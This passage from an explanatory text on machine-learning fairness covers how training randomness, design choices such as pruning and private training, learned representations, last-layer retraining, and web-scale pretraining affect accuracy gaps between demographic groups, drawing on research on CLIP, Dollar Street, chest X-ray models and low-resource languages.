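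In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) varied the training sample instead of the seed. They trained 101 models on resampled versions of COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. For nearly a quarter of the people in the test set, the models split about evenly, so any one model's prediction for them was close to a coin toss. Average error rates nevertheless differed little between racial groups. In census income data, predictions were less stable for men than for women. A developer who trains a single model and compares its error rates between groups may therefore mistake chance for bias, or miss a bias that most other runs would have had.

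### Is bias only a data problem?

In June 2020, users of PULSE, a system that generates a sharp face from a pixelated one, found that it turned a pixelated picture of Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's AI chief, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He predicted that the same system, trained on faces from Senegal, would make everyone look African. In the exchange that followed, collected by the online AI magazine The Gradient, LeCun denied having meant that data were the only cause, and listed features, architecture, the training objective and deployment as others. But he maintained that data had become the primary source of bias now that networks learn their own features. He argued that choosing one standard type of model over another would not in itself favour certain types of people.

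One of the replies, from El Mahdi El Mhamdi, pointed to the loss function. Changing the loss function can change the gap in error between groups even when the data stay the same. Suppose a model has to give one prediction for 80 people whose true value is 0 and 20 people whose true value is 10. Minimising the squared error gives a prediction of 2, which is off by 2 for the majority and 8 for the minority. Minimising the absolute error gives 0, which is right for the majority and off by 10 for the minority. El Mhamdi expected the absolute error to help Black people in the case of PULSE, but in this example it increases the error for the minority.

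PULSE's developers also blamed imbalanced data. After they trained the system on a more diverse dataset, its accuracy with respect to race still ranged from 79% to 90%, according to *Image Resolution in Black and White*.

In *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”* (2021), Hooker argues that a model's bias comes from design choices as well as from its dataset. These choices include how developers compress the model, whether they train it with privacy protections and how long they train it. Hooker also points out that correcting the data is expensive and requires developers to know in advance which attributes will cause trouble and to have complete labels for those attributes and all their proxies.

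### Pruning, private training and training length

Developers often prune a network, which means removing most of its weights so that it can run on a phone. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained networks to recognise blond hair in the celebrity photographs, with and without pruning. Removing 95% of the weights lowered average accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%. But the rate of false positives, here people wrongly classified as blond, rose by 49.5% of its original value for men and only 6.3% for women. Converting the percentage changes into rates gives a more mixed picture:

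| Group | False positives, full | False positives, pruned | Missed blonds, full | Missed blonds, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.9% | 1.4% | 62.7% | 67.9% |
| Women | 4.1% | 4.4% | 19.1% | 26.8% |
| Younger people | 2.6% | 2.7% | 21.4% | 28.6% |
| Older people | 3.2% | 4.3% | 24.5% | 33.1% |

Men had so few false positives before pruning that a rise of half a percentage point looks large in relative terms. In percentage points, the gap between men and women shrank slightly for both kinds of error. The gap between younger and older people grew for both, from 0.6 to about 1.6 points for false positives and from 3.1 to 4.6 points for blond people the model missed. The age results are therefore stronger evidence than the gender results that pruning can widen a gap.

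The effect also varies with what the network is predicting. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) measured how much networks exaggerated the association between facial features and being labelled "chubby". Removing 99.5% of the weights raised the score from 1.9 to 8.6 for big noses but lowered it from 1.0 to 0.4 for blond hair.

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect the finished model. Google PAIR's *Can a Model Be Differentially Private and Fair?* describes how training this way can reduce accuracy on under-represented subgroups. The usual method caps how far each example can pull the model's weights, which is called clipping, and then adds random noise. Suppose that 95 majority examples each pull a weight up by 0.5, and 5 minority examples, which the model fits badly, each pull it down by 9.5. Both pulls total 47.5, so they cancel. With a cap of 1, the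 majority's pull stays at 47.5 and the minority's falls to 5, so the weight moves in the majority's favour. Some tension between privacy and accuracy for small groups is unavoidable, because a very small group can affect a model only through a few individual records, whose influence the method is designed to limit.

Training length also matters. In the camel example, the background's relative weight was highest at the start of training and declined slowly, which suggests that stopping early would leave a model more dependent on the shortcut and less accurate on animals that contradict it. But longer training does not always help small groups. Sagawa and colleagues trained large networks until they made no errors on the training set, and the networks still did badly on blond men.

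### What these experiments isolate

In the pruning experiment, the researchers kept the images and labels the same and averaged over several models, so neither a change in the data nor a lucky random seed explains the results. This refutes the claim that the data alone determine a model's bias. LeCun's Senegal example instead keeps the system fixed and changes the data, and it is an equally good reason to think that data matter. Neither comparison shows which cause is larger in general, because the size of each effect depends on how much the experimenter changes the data or the procedure.

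The two causes also interact. In Sagawa and colleagues' simulations, a large model and a 90% majority together produced a worst-group error of about 55%. Changing either the model or the mix of data reduced the error sharply, so it can't be divided into a percentage from each. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) allows for this interaction. It uses the term "learning bias" for cases where choices such as the objective or the regularisation, which limits a model's complexity, suit some subgroups better than others.

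A model class can cause failures that more data will not fix. The model with a single offset for two clinics was an example, because it could not represent the difference between their machines. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves a general result of this kind and treats data, algorithm and architecture as three distinct sources of disparity. It suggests that the same limit could explain some disparities in large language models. However, the theorem applies only if the architecture is too limited to serve some group, and it does not establish that any particular language model has this limit. Large networks can represent so many functions that the more likely problem is often which one training selects.

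Comparisons between commercial models are weaker evidence about what causes a bias. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* describes a test in which a researcher took 617 records of people in long-term care, changed only the gendered words, and had language models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma described the same facts in more emotional terms when the patient appeared to be a woman, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. The article concludes that the bias reflected one model's training choices. That may be right, but the two companies also used different training data, so the test can't separate the effects of the data from those of the training procedure. It does show that a care provider can avoid this bias by choosing a different model.

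*Position: Don't Just “Fix it in Post”* (2026) points out that developers still have no theory that predicts a model's biases from its training data. Instead, they measure the bias after training, change something and measure again. Because models can vary so much between random seeds, developers need to train several after each change to know whether it made a difference.

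## What the learned representation contributes

A trained network has two parts. One part turns the input x into a representation, a list of numbers z = h(x), and the last layer computes a prediction from those numbers. For a yes-or-no outcome, the last layer is usually a weighted sum converted into a probability:

P(Y = 1 given x) = σ(w · z + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

One common network for chest X-rays reduces each image to 1,024 numbers before making a prediction. It may do badly on a group of patients because those numbers leave out something important, or because the last layer gives them the wrong weights. Developers can refit the last layer in minutes with a modest amount of data, but to add a missing feature they have to retrain the network, often on different data.

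### Variables chosen by hand

In models built on tables of records, people choose the representation when they choose the input variables. The model cannot recover information that those variables leave out, such as education in the employment model. If people in one group are at higher risk than others with the same recorded values, the model underestimates their risk, however many records it trains on.

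A variable can also do harm by standing in for something else. Gichoya, Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, describe an algorithm that predicted which hospital patients would have short stays, so that case managers could help them leave sooner. Patients from poorer postcodes tended to stay longer, so the algorithm, which never went into use, would have directed help away from them.

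The same review describes a widely used sepsis model whose inputs included doctors' orders for antibiotics. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so this input is least informative about the patients who most need an alert. At one US hospital system, the model caught only 7% of the sepsis cases that clinicians had missed, though this input may not have been the only reason.

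### Retraining only the last layer

A neural network learns its own representation, so developers do not know in advance whether it contains the core features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found a simple way to check. They trained a network in the usual way, discarded its last layer and froze the rest. They then used logistic regression to fit a new last layer to the network's representations of a small held-out set with equal numbers from every group. A penalty on the size of the weights pushed the new layer towards using only a few of the features. To use more of the data, they repeated the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights.

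Balancing the training data removes the benefit of using the shortcut. In the camel example, balancing reduces the average product of background and label from 0.8 to 0, so putting weight on the background no longer lowers the loss.

The table shows accuracy before and after retraining. The averages weight each group by its share of the training data.

| Task | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
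|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Blond hair | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The new layer's only input was the old representation, so the networks must already have been computing useful core features but giving them too little weight. Another test on Waterbirds supports this. A network trained on images in which the background always matched the bird had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on ordinary test images. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds.

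These networks had already trained on ImageNet, however, and may have learned about birds there. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) fitted a last layer to an ImageNet network that had never trained on Waterbirds, and its worst-group accuracy was 88.2%. Results on Waterbirds therefore show little about what a network learns from biased data. The images that pair a digit with a second picture provide better evidence, because Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on them from scratch. Some of these networks relied entirely on the digit and had a worst-group accuracy of zero, yet a new last layer could still recognise the second picture with high accuracy.

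Izmailov and colleagues also tested whether methods designed to protect the worst-off group produce better representations. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with a method that minimises the worst group's loss. After they retrained each model's last layer, the figures were 91.1% and 90.0%. Across six datasets, none of the specialised methods beat ordinary training by more than one or two points after this retraining, so most of their advantage had come from better weights in the last layer. The choice of network and pretraining data affected the representation much more.

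### Where a new last layer is not enough

Last-layer retraining depends on balanced data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated earlier reports that it worked even when the held-out set was as unbalanced as the training set, in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both sets. Retraining helped substantially only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it did harm when the balance was worse. Some of the earlier gains had come from techniques that balanced the groups indirectly, such as giving more weight to examples the first model got wrong. Developers therefore still need group labels, or some stand-in for them, at least in the held-out set.

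Even balanced data help with only some kinds of shift. Yang and colleagues rebalanced the training of the representation and of the last layer separately, by group or, where the groups were unknown, by outcome class. They sorted 12 datasets by their main type of shift and measured the change in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points, relative to ordinary training:

| Main type of shift | Representation rebalanced | Last layer rebalanced |
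|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Attribute generalisation | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Replacing the last layer can stop a network from relying on a shortcut or correct for a rare outcome, but it cannot supply features that the network never learned because a group was scarce or absent in the training data. Rebalancing the representation also did little for scarce groups, perhaps because showing a network the same few examples more often adds no new information.

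The representation can also mix the shortcut with the core feature. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch stuck to the skin nearby, and none of the malignant ones did. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%. But accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94.3% to 77.7%, so the false-alarm rate in that group almost quadrupled.

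Le and colleagues mapped which parts of the image activated individual features, though they caution that these maps may be inaccurate. Some features responded only to the lesion and some only to the patch. Others responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. A last layer can only weight such a feature as a whole, so it cannot keep the feature's response to the lesion while discarding its response to the patch. The retrained model was right about 98.6% of malignant lesions with a patch, but that figure may overstate its accuracy. No photographs of malignant lesions with patches existed, so the researchers pasted patches onto malignant images for both retraining and testing, and the model may have learned to recognise the pasting.

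Some useful information in a network's earlier layers is lost by the final layer. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, fitted a new classifier to each layer of a frozen network using only the original training data, and used labelled target data only to choose the best layer. Using an earlier layer instead of the final representation raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 82.0% on the blond-hair task and from 79.4% to 87.1% on Waterbirds. The difference on Waterbirds disappeared when they had plenty of target data to train the classifier. Earlier layers are therefore most useful when balanced data are scarce.

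Sometimes the core feature is hard to recover from the representation. When every training image paired a digit with the matching photograph of a car or truck, Kirichenko and colleagues could not accurately recover the type of vehicle. They could when as few as 1% of the training images broke this pairing. Izmailov and colleagues found that a new last layer brought little improvement on chest X-rays of collapsed lungs, where the shortcut is the chest tube. They suggest that the original layer already weighted the features well. If so, patients without a tube may be harder to diagnose from the features the network had learned.

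### Probing for demographic information

Researchers can use the same technique to test whether a representation contains information about race or sex. They freeze the network and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the attribute from z. If the probe does well on new cases, z contains the information in a form that a last layer could use. If it does no better than chance, a more complex classifier might still find the information.

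How much a probe can find depends on what the input contains. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained whole networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. On data from other institutions, the networks had an AUC of 0.91–0.99 for X-rays, 0.87–0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. The researchers then tested whether other patient characteristics could explain these results. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, diagnoses gave at most 0.61, and a model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. The information about race was spread across the X-ray, since a ninth of the image was usually enough to predict it, and it remained after filtering that left no recognisable anatomy.

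These networks were trained specifically to recognise race, so the results do not show that a network trained to diagnose disease would represent race. Race is also harder to detect in some kinds of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports that networks could accurately predict age and sex, but not race, from ultrasound videos of the heart. Any success they had with race seemed to come from characteristics that differed between the racial groups in the data. A probe can likewise succeed by detecting something correlated with the attribute, such as a disease or a type of scanner.

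### Encoded information need not affect the prediction

Suppose a representation has just two numbers: d, a sign of disease, and r, which is 1 for patients in one group and 0 for everyone else. A probe can identify the group perfectly. If the last layer's weights are 2 for d and 0 for r, r has no effect on the prediction. If the weights are 2 and 1, changing only r from 0 to 1 would raise a patient's predicted probability from 50% to 73%. The probe's score is the same in both cases because it depends on the representation, not on the last layer's weights.

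The same is true of real networks, though they spread such information over many numbers. Izmailov and colleagues used a probe to identify the background from a Waterbirds network's representation, with 91.4% accuracy in the group where the probe did worst. Retraining the last layer does not change the representation, so the background remains just as easy to detect, even though the predictions depend much less on the background.

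A weight of zero on r does not guarantee equal treatment either, because the sign d might be harder to see in one group or might itself be partly a stand-in for group membership. Altering the attribute in the input, as in the earlier chest X-ray example, tests more directly whether a model uses it. Gichoya and colleagues worry that doctors, who cannot see race in these images, would have difficulty noticing if a diagnostic model relied on it. They argue that the ability to predict race is not itself the important issue.

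### Why leaving out a group sometimes costs nothing

In some of the experiments on scarce groups, changing a group's share of the training data greatly affected the model's accuracy on that group, while in others it had almost no effect. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, propose that the representation explains the difference. Their latent separation hypothesis is that the balance between two groups in the training data matters more the further apart the groups lie in the pretrained model's representation. If sick patients from both groups have similar representations, and healthy patients do too, a last layer fitted to one group should also work for the other.

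They tested this on coloured handwritten digits, chest X-rays, skin lesions and online comments. For each attribute, such as sex or camera view, they divided the data into two groups and assembled 11 training sets of equal size, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. They trained a base model on separate data, fine-tuned it on each mix, and fitted a straight line to each group's accuracy against its share of the training set. A slope of 0.10 means that a group's accuracy rises by about 10 percentage points as its share goes from 0% to 100%.

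The slopes ranged from about 0 to 0.14. The X-ray model did about equally well on older patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had trained on none of them. The effects were much larger when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network than when they changed only the last layer:

| Dataset and attribute | Slope, whole network | Slope, last layer only |
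|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions: source of image | 0.129 | 0.020 |
| Comments: mention of sexual orientation | 0.094 | 0.000 |
| Skin lesions: place on the body | 0.082 | 0.010 |
| Skin lesions: sex | 0.058 | 0.004 |
| X-rays: frontal or side view | 0.034 | 0.001 |
| X-rays: sex | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| X-rays: white or non-white | −0.003 | −0.002 |
| Skin lesions: random split | −0.010 | −0.001 |

The random split should have a slope of zero, so slopes of about 0.01 on that dataset could be noise. A model that detects fluid around the lungs hardly depended on the racial mix of its fine-tuning data, even though the images come from MIMIC-CXR, one of the collections from which Gichoya and colleagues' networks could identify race with an AUC above 0.95.

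Alloula and colleagues checked three other explanations for why some groups benefit more from extra data: the group was rare in the base model's training data, the base model did badly on it, or its outcomes were unevenly distributed. None held across all the datasets, though the last two closely fitted the results on the comments dataset.

### A bound on the effect of the training mix

The theoretical argument uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event. Suppose the representation is a single number that can be low, medium or high. Among sick patients, the proportions are 50%, 30% and 20% in group 0, and 40%, 30% and 30% in group 1. The distance between the groups is half the sum of the absolute differences, ½ · (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1.

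A last layer divides the possible representations into those it calls sick and those it calls healthy. However it draws the line, the proportion of sick patients it gets right can differ between these two groups by at most 10 percentage points. Each group is also within 10 points of the figure for all sick patients together. If the distance is at most ε for both sick and healthy patients, any two last layers, with accuracies Acc′ and Acc″, satisfy

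|Acc′(group a) − Acc″(group a)| ≤ 2ε + |Acc′ − Acc″|.

Accuracy here means the average of the proportion correct among the sick and the proportion correct among the healthy. Each model's accuracy on the group is within ε of its overall accuracy, so two models' accuracies on the group can differ by at most 2ε plus the difference in their overall accuracy. In the experiments, the difference in overall accuracy was usually negligible. With ε = 0.1 and equal overall accuracy, changing the training mix could move a group's accuracy by at most 20 percentage points. By the same reasoning, the groups' true positive rates can differ by at most 10 points for any one model, as can their false positive rates, so close overlap also brings a model near to equalised odds.

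The theorem assumes that the representation stays fixed, that only the last layer changes, and that both models face the same test population. It therefore covers the setting in which the measured effects were small. Groups that overlap in the representation cannot be very sensitive to the mix, but the theorem does not imply that separated groups are sensitive. Overlap alone does not show that a model is good, since a representation that described everyone identically would have a distance of zero and be useless.

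The distance is also hard to measure. Alloula and colleagues estimated it separately for each number in the representation and took the average, which can miss differences in how the numbers combine. If two numbers are always equal in one group and always opposite in the other, each number on its own may have the same distribution in both groups. The average can therefore understate the true distance, so using it in the formula does not give a guaranteed limit. Small samples, in contrast, cause overestimates. In the skin-lesion data, with 1,000 test images, even random splits had an estimated distance above 0.25.

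Beyond the theorem, the evidence for the hypothesis is a correlation in which attributes with greater separation tended to have steeper slopes. The pattern also appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network or trained it from scratch. Correlations in those two settings ranged from 0.33 to 0.93, but each rests on only 5 to 11 attributes per dataset. The digits provide a cleaner comparison because the groups had equal sizes, outcomes and starting accuracy. Digits below five and digits of five or more were about twice as far apart as red and green digits. Accuracy fell sharply when one range of digits was missing from the fine-tuning data, but barely changed when one colour was missing.

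To test whether separation causes the sensitivity, Alloula and colleagues trained an X-ray model that was penalised for separating frontal and side views. Measured separation fell by 13% and the average slope dropped from 0.010 to zero, but overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%. This is weak evidence of a causal link, because a model that is worse at recognising the disease may respond less to its training mix for that reason alone.

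### Deciding which data to balance

Measuring separation takes only one pretrained model and some labelled examples, whereas fitting Rolf and colleagues' formula for how error falls as a group grows requires training many models. Developers can therefore measure separation before they decide what data to collect. Alloula and colleagues measured it in two large X-ray models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, each pretrained on more than a million images. In both, the groups furthest apart differed in how the X-ray was taken, such as the view or whether the scanner was portable. Age came next, followed by ethnicity and gender.

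The hypothesis predicted that balancing the fine-tuning data by type of image would help most. Balancing by view or procedure raised average group accuracy by about 2 to 3 percentage points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect. A developer with a limited budget could first make sure the data include enough of each type of image, then spend the rest of the budget on more or better-labelled examples.

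The method ranks attributes but does not give the best mix, and its results depend on how researchers define the groups. A model that is insensitive to the share of non-white patients may still be sensitive to the share of one ethnic group among them. Alloula and colleagues warn that people could misuse such results to justify not investing in data from marginalised groups. Their experiments kept the total amount of data fixed, so they do not measure how much a group would gain from more examples.

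## Whether training on very broad data removes the problem

Developers now build many systems on foundation models, which they train on hundreds of millions or billions of images and documents from the web and then adapt to particular tasks. The hope is that so little will fall outside the training data that distribution shift stops mattering. For that to happen, broad data would have to make a model accurate on more kinds of input and about equally accurate for different groups of people. The evidence for the first effect is much better than for the second.

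### What made CLIP robust

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images and the text that accompanied them online. The model turns each image and each caption into a list of numbers, and training moves an image's list closer to its own caption's list and further from the lists of other captions. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest phrase.

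Most models trained on ImageNet lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs that researchers collected in much the same way. CLIP lost 6. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, looked for the cause. Since target accuracy usually rises with source accuracy, they measured how far a model exceeds what its source accuracy would predict:

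ρ(f) = acc_target(f) − β(acc_source(f)).

Here β gives the usual target accuracy of ImageNet-trained models with the same source accuracy, and ρ is called effective robustness.

To isolate the effect of language, the researchers found the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on the images paired with this text, as CLIP is trained, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. The two models were about equally robust relative to their accuracy, and both were far less robust than OpenAI's CLIP.

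They then trained a CLIP-style model on a more varied set of 15 million Flickr images. It reached 37.9% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on the shifted test sets. A second model learned its representation from the images alone and used the captions only to search for class names. It reached 35.7% and 18.8%, with similar effective robustness.

The variety of CLIP's training images is the explanation for its robustness that remained after researchers ruled out several others. Changing the phrases that CLIP compares with each image did not explain the robustness, and neither did its type of loss function. Earlier work had already ruled out model size and the number of images, since training on a random subset of the images lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. Captions help indirectly, because they let developers train on varied images that nobody has sorted into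 classes.

### Removing look-alikes, then whole styles

A model trained on varied images from the web might learn features that carry over to new kinds of image, or its training data might already include the kinds of image that researchers use as tests.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested the second explanation on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. For each sketch in a test set, they found the most similar image in ImageNet, then removed every LAION image that resembled the sketch more closely than that image did, 8.3 million of about 201 million in total. CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%, whereas an ImageNet model with the same accuracy on photographs would score about 14%.

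Many other drawings remained, however. A test sketch of a dog could lose its closest matches while sketches of cats stayed in the training set. In a follow-up, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed the styles themselves. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, used most of them to train classifiers that separate photographs from drawings, paintings and graphics, and kept 57 million images that were almost certainly photographs. They compared CLIP models trained on this set and on two others of the same size:

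| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on drawings, paintings and graphics |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced with drawings, paintings and graphics | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When CLIP was trained without artwork, its accuracy on artwork fell by more than half. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, so adding more photographs would probably not have removed it. The researchers conclude that web-scale training only makes models appear to generalise outside their training distribution.

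Training on varied styles can help a model recognize a style it has not seen, though less than training on that style does. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by leaving out one style at a time. Accuracy on sketches was 19.5% after training almost entirely on photographs, and 30.1% after adding other styles, such as paintings and clip art, but no sketches. It rose to 44.3% when the training data also included sketches of the tested objects, so the other styles alone produced about two-fifths of the total improvement. The models failed on very rough drawings, however varied the other styles were.

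Partial coverage could reduce accuracy. When Kempf and colleagues added training sketches of some objects but not of the ones they tested, accuracy fell from 30.1% to 28.1%. They suspected that the model had learned a shortcut, labelling any sketch as one of the objects sketched in its training data. When they instead added sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers, accuracy rose to 36.9%. A web collection that shows a region mainly through its monuments might create a similar shortcut.

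### Household objects around the world

Photographs of people's homes show more directly than sketches who bears the errors. Dollar Street is a collection of 38,479 photographs of everyday things from 63 countries, with the income of each household. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) cites *Does object recognition work for everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) for accuracy gaps of up to 20% between regions.

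Richards and colleagues then tested 98 models, ranging from older ImageNet networks to CLIP models trained on 2 billion image-text pairs. Accuracy was highest for Europe and lowest for Africa. The gap between them averaged 14.5 percentage points for a standard family of ImageNet networks and was 17.0 points for the best CLIP model. It more than tripled between the weakest and strongest models, because accuracy rose almost twice as fast for Europe as for Africa. On GeoDE, another collection of household photographs, the gaps were smaller (5.0 and 6.5 points) and showed no clear trend as models improved.

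More recent results are mixed. *STAMP* (2026) reports that better models improve on Dollar Street for every income group, but that the gains in percentage points are larger for richer households. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues increased the training set from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs without using more computation. They report that this reduced differences in error between groups, whereas Richards and colleagues had found no such benefit from scale.

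However, the extra data made little difference to object recognition. The largest model's error rate fell from 48.6% to 47.4% on Dollar Street and from 25.6% to 24.9% on ImageNet. The model improved much more at guessing where a Dollar Street photograph was taken, with its error rate falling from 59.1% to 53.7%.

Part of the income gap comes from the labels. In Dollar Street, a straw mat that someone sleeps on may have the label "bed". Nwatu, Bai and colleagues found in *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) that the label did not match the object in an average of 38% of images per topic. When they described objects by function, such as "object used for sleeping", CLIP's gap between high and low incomes shrank by a median of 6 percentage points. This part of the gap is closer to concept shift than to a lack of images, since the model may recognise the mat as a mat.

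Another part of the regional gap comes from the model's last layer. Richards and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an ImageNet model on Dollar Street photographs. Accuracy on held-out Dollar Street images rose from 23.5% to 76.8%, and the gap between regions fell from 17.1 to 5.5 points. Much of that improvement may come from learning the dataset's own categories. The result on GeoDE is better evidence because the retraining used none of its images. Accuracy there rose from 65.4% to 77.0%, and the gap fell from 4.9 to 1.6 points. As on Waterbirds, the representation already contained much of the necessary information.

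### Fewer errors, wider gaps

Suppose an old model recognises 50% of objects in rich homes and 40% in poor ones, and a new model recognises 80% and 60%. The error rate in poor homes has fallen by a third, from 60% to 40%. But the gap between rich and poor homes has doubled from 10 to 20 points, and the error rate in poor homes is now twice the rate in rich ones, up from 1.2 times.

Broad data have shrunk the region outside the training data, and everyone benefits. The gap between groups has also grown, which the rise in the average from 45% to 70% hides. The fall in errors matters most to someone who wants an app to identify an object. The gap matters more when people compete for places, because a model that finds a larger share of the eligible people in one group than in another will give the first group more of the places.

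A widening gap need not be permanent. Accuracy is equal across groups when a model recognises nothing and when it recognises everything, so if one group improves first, the gap has to widen before it narrows. This may be why the gap grew on Dollar Street, where accuracy was low, but showed no clear trend on GeoDE, where accuracy was higher. However, the two collections also contain different objects, which could explain the different results.

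When training data is very broad, developers also no longer know what is outside it. Anyone could be fairly sure that an ImageNet model had trained on few drawings, but researchers had to label thousands of images and train classifiers to estimate how many drawings LAION contained.

### Chest X-rays and radiologists

Medical foundation models apply the same approach within one field. CheXzero learns from X-rays and their written reports, so nobody has to label each image with a disease. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 chest X-rays. It diagnosed three conditions about as well as the radiologists or better, with AUCs between 0.917 and 0.938. Yet for all three, the share of sick patients it missed varied more between demographic groups than the share the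 radiologists missed.

In a much larger collection from Boston, the model wrongly classified patients as healthy more often if they were women, Black or aged 18 to 40, and more often still if they were Black women. On Spanish X-rays, the share of missed cases differed by more than 5 percentage points between men and women for 31 of 48 findings. It differed by more than 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 for 45 of the 48 findings.

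*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that such gaps can reflect case mix, for instance if one group has more of the conditions that are hard to see. The comparison with radiologists partly addresses this, because they read the same images. The choice of threshold may also contribute. In the Boston data, groups that the model wrongly declared healthy more often tended to have fewer false alarms, as would happen if the model gave one group systematically lower disease scores and applied the same threshold to everyone. Patients would still be harmed just as much, but adjusting the scores might reduce the harm without new training data.

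Yang and colleagues suggest that the model's encoding of demographic information might drive the bias, since a probe identified Black patients from its representation with an AUC of 0.78. A later experiment counts against this explanation. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, froze a foundation model called Rad-DINO and compared several ways of building a diagnostic model on it. They balanced the test set so that differences in prevalence could not explain gaps in performance between groups. The versions that used only early layers had the largest gaps, even though they encoded race least strongly.

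The most accurate version raised the AUC for pneumonia from 0.791 to 0.855 and also raised it for the other seven labels. The gaps between groups shrank for some findings and grew for others. These results come from one dataset and one foundation model, but they show that higher accuracy does not reliably shrink the gaps.

With general-purpose language models, researchers can again change only the patient's race or sex in the text. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* did this with eight versions of each of 286 cases, using GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Basic prompts produced ten significant differences in accuracy between groups. Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning produced none, though the study could have missed small differences. Case mix cannot explain the ten differences, because every group had the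 same cases. The improvement with step-by-step prompts suggests that the models already had the medical knowledge they needed.

### Languages with little text online

Language models have the same problem with low-resource languages, which have little available text. Telugu, for example, makes up less than 0.04% of the web, according to Wang and colleagues.

In translation, the gap between high-resource and low-resource languages is narrowing. *M-GATE* (2026) plotted models' scores against their release dates. The average for low-resource languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51, and the best recent models reached about 0.74. The average for high-resource languages rose only from 0.82 to 0.85, so the gap shrank from 0.49 to 0.34. It narrowed partly because high-resource languages have little room left to improve, but the gain for low-resource languages is still large.

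The remaining gap depends heavily on the model. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) had models translate text through sequences of languages and back. Gemini 3 Flash scored 93.0 on high-resource sequences and 79.4 on low-resource ones. The next-best model scored 64.4 on the low-resource sequences.

Models have made less progress on other tasks. *Left Behind* (2026) found that models scored 13.8 to 16.7 percentage points lower in Kazakh and Mongolian than in English. The only model designed for many languages did worst, answering in a related but wrong language. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Costa-jussà, 2026) tested seven AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, in ten languages other than English. With three attempts at each task, their success rates were 8.8 to 18.4 points lower than in English.

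Larger models did not have smaller gaps in that test. This is consistent with the trend in translation, because newer models differ from older ones in more than size, and operating tools is a different skill from translating. Faulty translation of the tasks explains little of the gap, because it affected at most 6.4% of the combinations of task and language. Costa-jussà attributes 55% of the gap to the models themselves.

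### A scarce dialect and a prejudice against it

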